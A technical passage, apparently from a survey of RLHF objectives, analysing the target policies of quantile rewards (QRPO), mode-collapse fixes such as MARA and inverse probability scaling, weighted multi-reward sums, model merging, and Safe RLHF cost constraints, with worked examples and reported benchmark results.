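The uniform distribution of $q$ also makes the tilted policy's constant $Z(x)$ easy to compute, so training no longer needs pairs of responses to cancel it, as DPO does. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that with the quantile reward as utility the constant is the same for every prompt:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

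The log-probability ratio that the optimum gives to each response is then known exactly:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{q(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

Their method, QRPO, trains the policy to match this number by ordinary least-squares regression on single responses. It needs no pairs of responses and no sampling from the model during training. It also works with any other $\Phi(q)$ whose normalising integral is finite.

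With the raw reward, the same regression would require estimating $Z(x)$ from samples. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if the rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a reasonable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ responses per prompt, because a few extremely rare rewards dominate the average of the exponentials.

The formula implies that at $\beta = 0.1$ the target raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers the rest. At $\beta = 0.01$ it raises the probability of only the top 5%.

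Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. REBEL fits the raw reward difference between two responses, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for length. For conversation, they fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on the Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback datasets. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LeetCode programming problems, with the share of passed test cases as the reward. The AlpacaEval 2 columns show length-controlled win rates against the benchmark's reference answers.

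| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

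QRPO did best with Llama, but its results with Mistral were mixed. Without the length correction, DPO beat QRPO on both datasets with Mistral, by 49.8% to 46.6% and by 39.0% to 36.7%. On LeetCode, QRPO led DPO by 2.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 across three training runs.

These results support QRPO as a training method more than they support ranks as a utility. REBEL is the closest comparison because it aims at the raw tilt, but it also differs from QRPO in learning from pairs. Both methods produced policies with little bias towards long answers, so ranks can't be the reason. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the low bias to using the reward model's scores directly rather than converting them to preferences.

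The estimates of $q$ were also very rough. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used one base response per prompt, so each estimated quantile was either 0 or 1. That can work with the identity utility because the errors average out in a least-squares regression. With a curved $\Phi$, they would no longer average out. For example, the logarithm would turn an estimated quantile of 0 into minus infinity.

### Why the choice of curve fades under a strong tilt

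As $\beta$ shrinks, the tilted policy concentrates on quantiles near 1. Over such a narrow range, a smooth curve is almost a straight line:

$$\Phi(q) \approx \Phi(1) - \Phi'(1)\,(1-q)$$

The constant $\Phi(1)$ cancels, so the policy depends only on $\beta/\Phi'(1)$. The curves $q$ and $\log q$ both have slope 1 at $q = 1$, so they give nearly the same target policy for the same small $\beta$. The curve $q^2$ has slope 2 there, so it gives nearly the same policy when $\beta$ is twice as large.

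Matrenok and colleagues prove this when rewards are continuous and $\Phi$ is smooth, strictly increasing and finite, with a positive slope at 1. Once $\beta$ is adjusted for the slopes, the KL divergence between the two target policies shrinks at least as fast as $\beta$. Their leading term for the divergence can be negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence, but the bound still holds. For $q$ and $\log q$, direct expansion gives a divergence of about $2.5\beta^2$, or 0.00025 nats at $\beta = 0.01$.

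This goes further than the earlier point that every transformation picks the top response as $\beta$ approaches 0, because here the policies agree while still spreading probability over many responses.

A hard threshold doesn't meet the conditions, because its slope at the top is zero. The threshold's policy never favours the 99th percentile over the 90th, however small $\beta$ gets. The raw reward doesn't meet them either if its base distribution is Gaussian, because the corresponding curve rises to infinity at $q = 1$. How small $\beta$ must be also depends on the curve. The slope of $e^{10q}$ changes a lot within the top tenth, so at 1.20 nats its policy still differs greatly from the identity's.

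QRPO's conversation experiments used $\beta$ between 0.0003 and 0.003, far into the range where smooth curves have practically the same target. Matrenok and colleagues report that $\log q$ did slightly worse than $q$ in preliminary experiments, but the difference probably came from training. Experiments at such small values of $\beta$ therefore can't show which smooth curve is the better target.

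### What ranks leave out

A quantile reward records that one response scored higher than another, but not by how much. Suppose all the responses to a prompt have rewards within 0.1 of each other. Annotators would prefer the best to the worst only 52% of the time, and the raw reward at $\beta = 1$ would multiply the odds of the best against the worst by 1.1. The identity utility at $\beta = 1/8$ would multiply them by $e^8$, about 3,000. It moves the policy 1.08 nats from the base model on every prompt, whether the differences in reward are real or mostly noise. The raw reward, by contrast, moves the policy further on prompts where the rewards are more spread out.

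Ranks also omit the size of reward differences. In the four-response example, the identity tilt at 1.52 nats gives D a 10% probability, compared with 41% for the raw reward. D would get the same 10% whether its reward was 2.01 or 600. This helps if the reward model has overrated D, but hurts if D is the only response that solves the user's problem.

With Gaussian rewards, best-of-8 raises the average reward by 1.42 standard deviations, while the raw tilt raises it by 1.55 at the same KL. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that plain best-of-n falls short of the best trade-off between reward and KL unless $n$ is large, about 50 in its example. Its alternative also draws $n$ responses but picks one at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the raw reward. The choice then depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, and the resulting policy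 approaches the raw tilt as $n$ grows.

Ties cause a different problem. Suppose a checker marks answers right or wrong, and a share $p$ of base responses is right. Matrenok and colleagues count a tie as a full win, so right answers have $q = 1$ and wrong ones $q = 1-p$, a gap of $p$. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which makes the gap 0.5 on every prompt. If the base policy is right 1% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier for a right answer is 1.1 times that for a wrong one under the first convention and 148 times under the second. The formula $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ also fails when many responses tie, so Matrenok and colleagues give a separate one for rewards with few possible values.

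Finally, ranks become less informative as the policy improves. With 100 base responses per prompt, every response that beats all of them gets the same estimated quantile of 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds, with the latest policy as the new base. Two rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to best-of-64 if the ranks are recomputed against the new base, but only to best-of-15 if the second round reuses the original ranks.

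## What a function of the reward alone cannot change

The utilities so far differ in shape, but within a single prompt each is a function of the reward. Even the quantile reward is, because two responses with the same reward have the same rank. This dependence on the reward limits how any of them can change the tilted policy.

### Equal rewards keep their base odds

Let $u = f(r)$ for any function $f$, increasing or not. Two responses with the same reward then have the same utility, so their odds multiplier is 1 and they keep their base odds for any positive $\beta$. Subtracting a reference reward before applying $f$ doesn't change this, because both responses to a prompt have the same reference.

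Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score. The limit matters most when the reward is a verdict from an automatic checker, such as whether code passes its tests. Let $p_0$ be the share of base responses that pass, $p$ the share under the tilted policy, and $d$ the difference in utility between a pass and a fail. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

For a pass/fail reward, every increasing transformation can only change $d$, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. This changes how often the policy passes, but the passing responses keep the same relative proportions as in the base policy.

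Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this relation to argue that developers should choose a target pass rate instead of $\beta$. With $d = 1$, a pass rate of 90% requires $\beta \approx 0.23$ if the base policy passes 10% of the time, and $\beta \approx 0.45$ if it passes half the time. On a prompt where the base policy passes 1% of the time, $\beta \approx 0.23$ would give a pass rate of only about 45%.

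As $\beta$ approaches 0, the tilted policy approaches the base policy conditioned on passing, as with a hard threshold. Dymetman proves that, of all policies that always pass, this one is closest to the base policy in KL, at a distance of $-\log p_0$, where $p_0$ is the base policy's probability of passing. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same average reward as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

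### Changing the penalty instead of the reward

A developer might try to escape the limit by replacing the usual penalty, the reverse KL $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, with the forward KL $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. The forward KL averages $\log(\pi_0/\pi)$ over the base policy's responses, so it becomes large when the new policy almost never produces responses that the base policy often produces. People therefore often expect it to preserve diversity.

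Its optimum is easy to derive. Moving a little probability to response $y$ changes the objective at the rate $r(y) + \beta\,\pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise a further move would help. Call the common value $\Lambda$ and solve for $\pi$:

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}, \qquad \Lambda > \max_y r(y)$$

The constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give this formula and point out that it belongs to a different family from the exponential tilt. But any policy of the form $\pi_0$ times a function of the reward is also an exponential tilt for some transformed reward. Here the utility is

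$$u = -\beta\log(\Lambda - r) + \beta\log\beta$$

This is an increasing, convex function of the reward, and it gets steeper as $r$ approaches $\Lambda$. So training with a forward-KL penalty on the raw reward has the same target as training with the usual penalty on this transformed reward. Responses with equal rewards still have the same odds relative to each other as in the base model.

The next table compares three policies in the original four-response example, each 1.52 nats from the base in reverse KL.

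| Response | Reward | Base | Log-sigmoid | Raw reward, reverse-KL penalty | Raw reward, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| C | 2 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| D | 6 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The forward-KL penalty has the opposite effect to the log-sigmoid. It leaves more probability on the worst response, as its reputation suggests, but it also gives more to the response with the highest reward. If the reward model has overrated D, the forward-KL target is the worst of the three.

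Some developers use the forward KL penalty without intending to. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, show that K3, the estimator GRPO uses for the reverse KL, gives correct values on average but has the gradient of the forward KL. Because GRPO applies K3 to each token separately, the formula for complete responses only loosely describes GRPO's target policy.

### Letting the utility depend on the base policy

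The limit disappears once the utility can depend on $\pi_0$ as well as on the reward. As noted in the discussion of rank-based rewards, setting $u = \beta\log(\pi_{\text{target}}/\pi_0)$ makes any target distribution over responses the base policy can produce a tilted policy, because $\pi_0\,e^{u/\beta}$ then equals $\pi_{\text{target}}$. Any response the target excludes has a utility of minus infinity.

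An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across responses, is one such utility. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a bonus with weight $\eta$ to the usual objective gives a target proportional to $\pi_0^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r/(\beta+\eta)}$. With $\eta = \beta$, base odds of 30 to 1 between two equally rewarded responses shrink to about 5.5 to 1. But the bonus also flattens the odds between bad responses, which makes rare nonsense more likely.

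### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more selective correction. They argue that mode collapse, the loss of variety often seen in fine-tuned models, is optimal under the training objective itself in two common situations.

The first case is a small $\beta$ with unequal rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by $e^{100}$, about $10^{43}$. The second case is a set of correct answers with equal rewards but very different base probabilities. The target policy then keeps the base policy's imbalance, and lowering $\beta$ doesn't reduce it.

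*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the base policy does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be as small as $10^{-43}$, which is too small for any user ever to see the response. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a diverse target gives every high-reward response a high probability. By that standard, even a policy that exactly preserves the base policy's variety among correct answers can count as collapsed.

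Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), equalises all responses above a reward threshold $\tau$. It picks an anchor $z$, usually the response above the threshold with the highest base probability, and uses the utility

$$u(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau \\ r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_0(z) - \log\pi_0(y)\big) & \text{if } r(y) \ge \tau\end{cases}$$

For a response above the threshold, $\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$ simplifies to $\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, which doesn't depend on $y$, so all such responses have the same probability in the target. Responses below the threshold keep their usual weights.

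Suppose a checker replaces the reward model in the four-response example and gives B, C and D a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.25$ and B as the anchor, the targets are as follows.

| Response | Base | Pass/fail reward | Tilted policy | MARA utility | MARA policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.730 | 1 | 0.329 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | 0.219 | 1.30 | 0.329 |
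| D | 0.01 | 1 | 0.024 | 1.85 | 0.329 |
| KL from base | 0 | – | 0.78 | – | 1.56 |

The pass rates are nearly the same (97% and 99%), but the MARA policy is twice as far from the base policy. The two policies cannot be compared at the same KL here, because the plain pass/fail tilt can never be more than $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$ nats from the base.

The utility contains $\beta$, so it is correct for only one penalty strength. If a developer computed these utilities for $\beta = 0.25$ and then trained with $\beta = 0.125$, the passing responses would get probabilities inversely proportional to their base probabilities, and D would get about 87%.

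When rewards come from a reward model instead of a checker, MARA also removes any preference among responses above the threshold $\tau$. In that case, GX-Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to an upper percentile of the rewards in each training batch. They also choose the anchor from that batch, so the method needs no extra sampling.

### Experiments with MARA

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, has to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number in the correct format gets a reward of 1. With the plain reward, across several KL coefficients and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one of the answers. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often, and they followed the format just as well.

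GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their account of the target, but the collapse was more extreme than the target implies. The two answers have equal rewards, so the exact optimum would keep the base policy's odds between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base policy favours, so the others must have settled on 2. The target can't explain those runs at all, so at least some of the collapse came from training.

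In a second experiment, they used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B to answer everyday chat requests. They built MARA on REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a critic-free algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others. They then drew ten responses to each test prompt, scored them with a different reward model and estimated how many distinct ideas the ten contained.

| Method | Training reward | Test reward, different model | Distinct ideas in ten responses | Semantic diversity |
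|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward-KL version improved both the test reward and the number of distinct ideas. The reverse-KL version, to which the formula above applies directly, gained less, and its leads over RLOO were only about one standard error. Neither version increased semantic diversity, which measures how much the responses differ in meaning.

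The third experiment used chemical language models, which generate molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a target protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method for this task, and counted the unique molecules above a reward threshold after 10,000 evaluations. In their main results, the count was higher with MARA than without it in all four comparisons, for example 6,834 against 6,569 on one task at a threshold of 0.80, and 1,235 against 1,098 on a harder task at 0.85.

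These gains depend on sigma, which scales the reward in REINVENT. The main results use a sigma of 128. At 256, MARA found more molecules in only one of the four comparisons. Plain REINVENT at that setting found 1,488 on the harder task at 0.85, more than MARA found there at any sigma. The chemistry results therefore show a small benefit at best.

### Collapse that comes from training

Dymetman notes that models trained on pass/fail rewards sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. The exact target can't cause this on the training prompts, because it makes every passing response more probable than it was under the base policy. Many attempts are therefore at least as likely to include a success.

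He traces the collapse instead to the limits of the policy being trained. In his toy example, each response is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy found in training puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta = 0.1$, it puts 97% on just one of them. The target spreads its probability over all nine passing sequences, but this policy can't represent that distribution, and repeating one token is an easy way to pass.

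A more flexible policy that could represent the target also collapsed when $\beta$ was small. Starting from a solution trained with a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that the path training takes is a cause.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes one way this can happen. It considers a policy with one adjustable score, or logit, for each outcome, trained by gradient ascent on the average reward. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average). At the start of the pass/fail example, B, C and D all have an advantage of 0.6, but B's logit rises at a rate of 0.18 and C's at only 0.054 because B is more common. If training follows this rule until 97% of responses pass, B has 92% of the probability, C 5% and D 0.4%.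 At the same pass rate, the tilted policy gives them 73%, 22% and 2.4%.

Whether the policy collapses depends on the regularisation and the update rule, so Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation or algorithm is too strong. With a KL penalty, the objective has a different optimum, which keeps the base odds. Under the natural gradient, which corrects for how the policy's parameters affect its probabilities, each logit rises at a rate equal to the advantage alone, so equally rewarded outcomes keep their odds.

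### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes have in the update. In their model, training then converges to

$$p(y) = \frac{r(y)}{\sum_{y'} r(y')}$$

The probabilities are proportional to the reward itself, so an outcome with twice the reward is twice as likely. With a pass/fail reward, all passing outcomes are equally likely, as they are with MARA when $\beta$ is close to 0.

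Adding 10 to every reward makes this rule's target policy almost uniform, whereas an exponentially tilted policy wouldn't change. Doubling every reward strengthens an exponential tilt but has no effect on this target. The rule also requires non-negative rewards, which excludes raw Bradley-Terry scores.

The method also changes the update as well as the reward. The average of $r/p$ under the policy equals the sum of all rewards for every policy, so it can't be maximised in the ordinary sense. The method works because the gradient calculation treats $p$ as a fixed number. Adding a KL penalty moves the result back towards the base policy.

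Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, by adding it to GRPO and training Gemma-3 4B. The share of valid solutions that the model found over repeated samples rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional block structures and from 10% to 61% for Boolean expressions. The method also found more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, but the protein and reward formula differed from those in the MARA experiments, so the gains aren't comparable.

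The implementation estimates $p$ by counting how often each outcome appears in a group of sampled responses. It found only 18% of the causal graphs with groups of 4, little more than plain GRPO did. Free-form text poses a bigger problem, because all the responses in a group are usually different. Each then has the same estimated probability, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number, which GRPO's normalisation cancels. The method needs a way to recognise when two responses give the same answer.

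### When the base policy's preferences are worth keeping

MARA treats every string as a separate response. Suppose ten ordinary solutions to a problem each have a base probability of 1%, and a million padded or garbled versions that reach the right answer together have another 1%. Conditioning the base policy on passing gives the ordinary solutions 91% of the probability. MARA's exact target gives them 0.001%, because it weights all passing strings equally and only ten of the roughly one million are ordinary solutions. If responses could be arbitrarily long, there could be infinitely many passing strings, and no equal distribution over them would exist.

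Training doesn't get close to this target, since the policy would first have to produce the garbled versions. But the example shows why the base policy's probabilities matter. They carry much of the information about fluency and clear reasoning that a checker misses when it looks only at the final answer. Dymetman therefore regards the base policy conditioned on passing as the natural target, because it preserves as much of the base model as perfect validity allows. He suggests training towards it directly, for instance by minimising the forward KL from that conditioned policy to the model, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on base responses that pass.

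Equal treatment also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. If D passes only because of a bug in the tests, the plain tilt produces it 2.4% of the time and MARA 33% of the time. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve low-quality responses if the reward doesn't penalise them.

Equalising makes most sense when the outcomes are distinct things that the checker evaluates well, such as candidate molecules or hypotheses. One possible compromise is to halve the logarithmic term in MARA's utility, which replaces the base odds between passing responses with their square roots. B, C and D would then make up 58%, 32% and 11% of the passing responses.

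## Weighted sums: trading one criterion against another at a fixed rate

Developers rarely want only one thing from a response. They may want it to be helpful, harmless and accurate, and they often train a separate reward model for each criterion. The exponent takes a single number, so they have to combine the rewards. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a standard way to do so, which is a weighted sum:

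$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

### A sum of rewards is a product of tilts

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the tilted policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each reward model reweights the base policy by its own factor, and the factors multiply. If helpfulness alone would multiply the odds between two responses by 100 and harmlessness alone would divide them by 100, equal weights leave the odds unchanged.

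The same policy can be built from models tuned on one reward each. Let $\pi_i$ be the tilted policy for $r_i$ alone, at the same $\beta$. Then $e^{r_i/\beta}$ equals $\pi_i/\pi_0$ up to a factor that depends only on the prompt, and substituting gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives this result for weights with any sum. If the weights sum to 1, the base policy cancels out and the target is the weighted geometric mean of the tuned policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1.

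Suppose someone asks which household chemicals make poisonous gas, and the model has three possible responses. The table gives their rewards relative to a reference for each criterion, with $\beta = 4$.

| Response | Base | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Tuned on helpfulness | Tuned on harmlessness | Geometric mean, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.50 | +5 | −3 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
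| Careful warning | 0.20 | +1 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | −3 | +5 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The two tuned policies are very different, but their geometric mean is the base policy. All three responses have the same total reward, so training on the equally weighted sum would not change the policy on this prompt at any $\beta$.

### Combining tuned models without retraining

A developer who trains on the weighted sum has to train again for every new set of weights. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training one model per reward and combining the models only when generating text. For each candidate next token, the method takes the geometric mean of the models' probabilities by raising each probability to the power of its model's weight and multiplying the results. It then picks the token with the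 highest product. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The models must share a tokenizer, and all of them must be in memory.

The formula holds for complete responses, so applying it token by token is an approximation. Suppose two models each start a response with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "No", they have the same probabilities for what follows, but after "Yes", one picks the first of two continuations 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time. The geometric mean over complete responses gives "Yes" a probability of only 37.5%, because the models assign different probabilities to every response that begins that way. The token-level rule gives "Yes" 50% because it uses only the probabilities of the next token.

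Errors in the tuned models lower the value by at most an amount proportional to their size. If every model's log-probabilities are within $L$ of its exact optimum's on every response, the log-probabilities of the exact geometric mean are within $2L$ of the target's. By the identity from the start, its value is then at most $2\beta L$ below the best. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound.

Shi and colleagues compared this method with retraining at each weighting, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, the combined models generally reached better trade-offs than the retrained ones. On an assistant task, retraining was better at balancing harmlessness and humour. Both methods aim at the same policy, so these differences must come from training or decoding. The differences may also reflect different distances from the base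 policy, which they could not measure because always picking the top token doesn't give a distribution to sample from.

The weights can be negative. With a weight of 5 on a model tuned for better answers and −4 on one tuned for safer answers, the harmlessness score fell to −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the first model alone. So someone with a safety-tuned model can use it to make another model more harmful, without training a harmful one.

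Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, use an approximation that takes less compute. They also tune one model per reward from a shared starting point, but then average the models' parameters, so only one model has to be run. If the tuned models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits. More generally, the two methods give similar results when fine-tuning has changed the parameters only a little.

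With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two rewards, the averaged models did about as well as models retrained at many weightings. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each method's trade-offs and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining scored 0.340. On Reddit summaries, averaging scored 1.176 and retraining scored 1.186.

Shi and colleagues prove that for some networks and rewards, no average of the parameters gives the optimal policy. In a simple example they give, reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices in an attention layer leaves a model's output unchanged, but averaging the reversed matrices with the originals gives zero. Such an extreme failure is unlikely when the models share a starting point. Still, in their assistant experiment with three equally weighted rewards, combining predictions gave a total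 reward 12.8% higher than averaging parameters.

Later work mostly tries to close this gap. *Merge and Guide* (2025) trains the starting models on mixtures of the rewards instead of single rewards, averages them, then uses a model that predicts reward to steer the averaged model during decoding. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) learns mixing coefficients that vary with the prompt and the layer. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares averaged models with models trained directly at the desired weight. Averaging came closer to direct training overall than picking the nearest model already trained, but at a weight of 0.9 its reward fell well short of the directly trained model's. That result comes from one training run per model.

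*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) objects that these methods produce intermediate trade-offs through a combination rule, without ever optimising for them. With exact tilted policies this loses nothing, because their geometric mean is the optimum for the weighted sum. The objection applies in practice because real models are trained imperfectly and are combined token by token or averaged in parameter space.

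### One price at every level

All of these methods share the weighted sum's main property, which is that criteria trade off at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a one-point gain in helpfulness always offsets a one-point loss in harmlessness, however good or bad the response already is on either.

The detailed instructions would beat the helpfulness reference with probability 0.993 and the harmlessness reference with probability 0.047. The careful warning would beat each reference with probability 0.73. The two responses have the same total reward because raw rewards are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. The instructions have odds of 148 to 1 on helpfulness and about 1 to 20 on harmlessness, which multiply to 7.4. The warning has odds of 2.7 to 1 on both, which also multiply to 7.4.

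Wang and colleagues consider this the key problem with summing raw rewards. In their example, a response that wins 90% of the time on each of two properties gets the same total as one that wins 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. They sum log-probabilities instead, which the next section covers.

No choice of weights puts the careful warning ahead of both alternatives. If harmlessness counts three times as much as helpfulness, the totals are −4 for the instructions, 4 for the warning and 12 for the refusal. The warning now ranks above the instructions but far below the refusal, whose very high harmlessness score also counts three times. If helpfulness counts more than harmlessness, the instructions come first.

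A high enough helpfulness score can still offset any failure. With weights of three to one, a response with +13 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness ties with the warning. Yet raising helpfulness from +5 to +13 improves the chance of beating the reference by less than one percentage point.

A fixed rate is reasonable when people would accept trading one criterion for the other. For example, a somewhat longer summary may be worth having if it is more complete. The rate must still be right over the whole range of scores that the policy will reach.

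### How the scale of a reward changes its weight

A weighted sum needs no reference rewards, because constants that depend only on the prompt cancel, as they do for a single raw reward. Multiplying one reward by a constant changes the tilted policy, because doubling $r_2$ has the same effect as doubling $w_2$.

Suppose the harmlessness model is overconfident and doubles every score. The instructions now total 5 − 6 = −1 and the warning 1 + 2 = 3, so at $\beta = 1$ the tie becomes a multiplier of 55 in the warning's favour. If the helpfulness model doubles its scores instead, the multiplier is 55 in favour of the instructions. A developer could correct such an error in a single raw reward by adjusting $\beta$, but with two rewards $\beta$ rescales both and leaves their ratio wrong.

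This can happen without anyone making a mistake. If annotators agree more often about which response is safer than about which is more helpful, a Bradley-Terry model spreads its safety scores further apart than its helpfulness scores. Safety then has more influence on the sum, even though the written weights are equal.

For *Nautile-370M* (2026), a small reasoning model, a language model judge gave each response marks from 1 to 5 on three criteria and an overall mark from 0 to 100. The developers divided each mark by its maximum before averaging, because the overall mark would otherwise have dominated the average. This makes the ranges similar, but a mark's influence depends on how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. If every response to a prompt gets an overall mark near 80, that mark has almost no effect, whatever its nominal weight.

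Another remedy is to standardise each reward separately. With GRPO, developers usually add the rewards first and standardise only the total within each group. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises the individual rewards to prevent an imbalance of scales. GDPO, a related method that *SAW* (2026) describes, standardises each reward within the group, adds the results and then standardises again over the whole batch. GDPO also addresses a second problem with standardising only the total. In a group of two responses where one meets neither of two criteria, the other gets the same standardised total whether it meets one criterion or both.

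But standardising within a group replaces the weight $w_i$ with $w_i/s_i(x)$, where $s_i(x)$ is the spread of that reward on that prompt. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, and helpfulness always has a spread of 2. On a cooking question where the harmlessness scores have a spread of 0.1, one point of harmlessness counts as much as 20 points of helpfulness. On a dangerous question where the spread is 4, it counts as much as half a point. The method therefore gives each point of harmlessness the least weight on the prompts where harmlessness varies most. The spreads also change as the policy improves, so the trade-off rates change during training.

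### Constraints on averages

Developers can set a limit instead of choosing a weight. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses and marked each response safe or unsafe. These labels set the cost model's zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone could not do.

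Dai and colleagues first state the goal they want, which is to maximise helpfulness while every response has a cost of at most zero. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they require only that the *average* cost stay below a limit. They then solve the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty per unit of cost that rises while the average is over the limit and falls while it is under. With the KL penalty included, the optimum for a given $\lambda$ is

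$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is again a weighted-sum tilt. The constraint only determines the weight $\lambda$, which is zero if the policy would meet the limit without the constraint. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this structure to find $\lambda$ before training the policy. For a limit of zero, the best value of the weighted objective at a given $\lambda$ is the average of $\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)$ over prompts, where $Z_\lambda$ is the normalising constant of $\pi_\lambda$. The right $\lambda$ minimises this average.

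Because the target is a weighted-sum tilt, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If harmfulness is the negative of harmlessness, the instructions in the example score +3, the warning −1 and the refusal −5. The base policy's average harmfulness is −0.2, which already meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are harmful. Maximising helpfulness under that limit at $\beta = 4$ gives $\lambda \approx 0.93$ and a policy that provides the instructions 53% of the time.

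Averaging failures instead of costs gives a very different result. Suppose a response counts as 1 if its cost is above zero and as 0 otherwise, and the limit on the average is 5%. The optimal policy then gives the instructions 5% of the time, the warning 61% and the refusal 34%. The optimisation method is the same, but each response's cost now passes through a nonlinear function before averaging.

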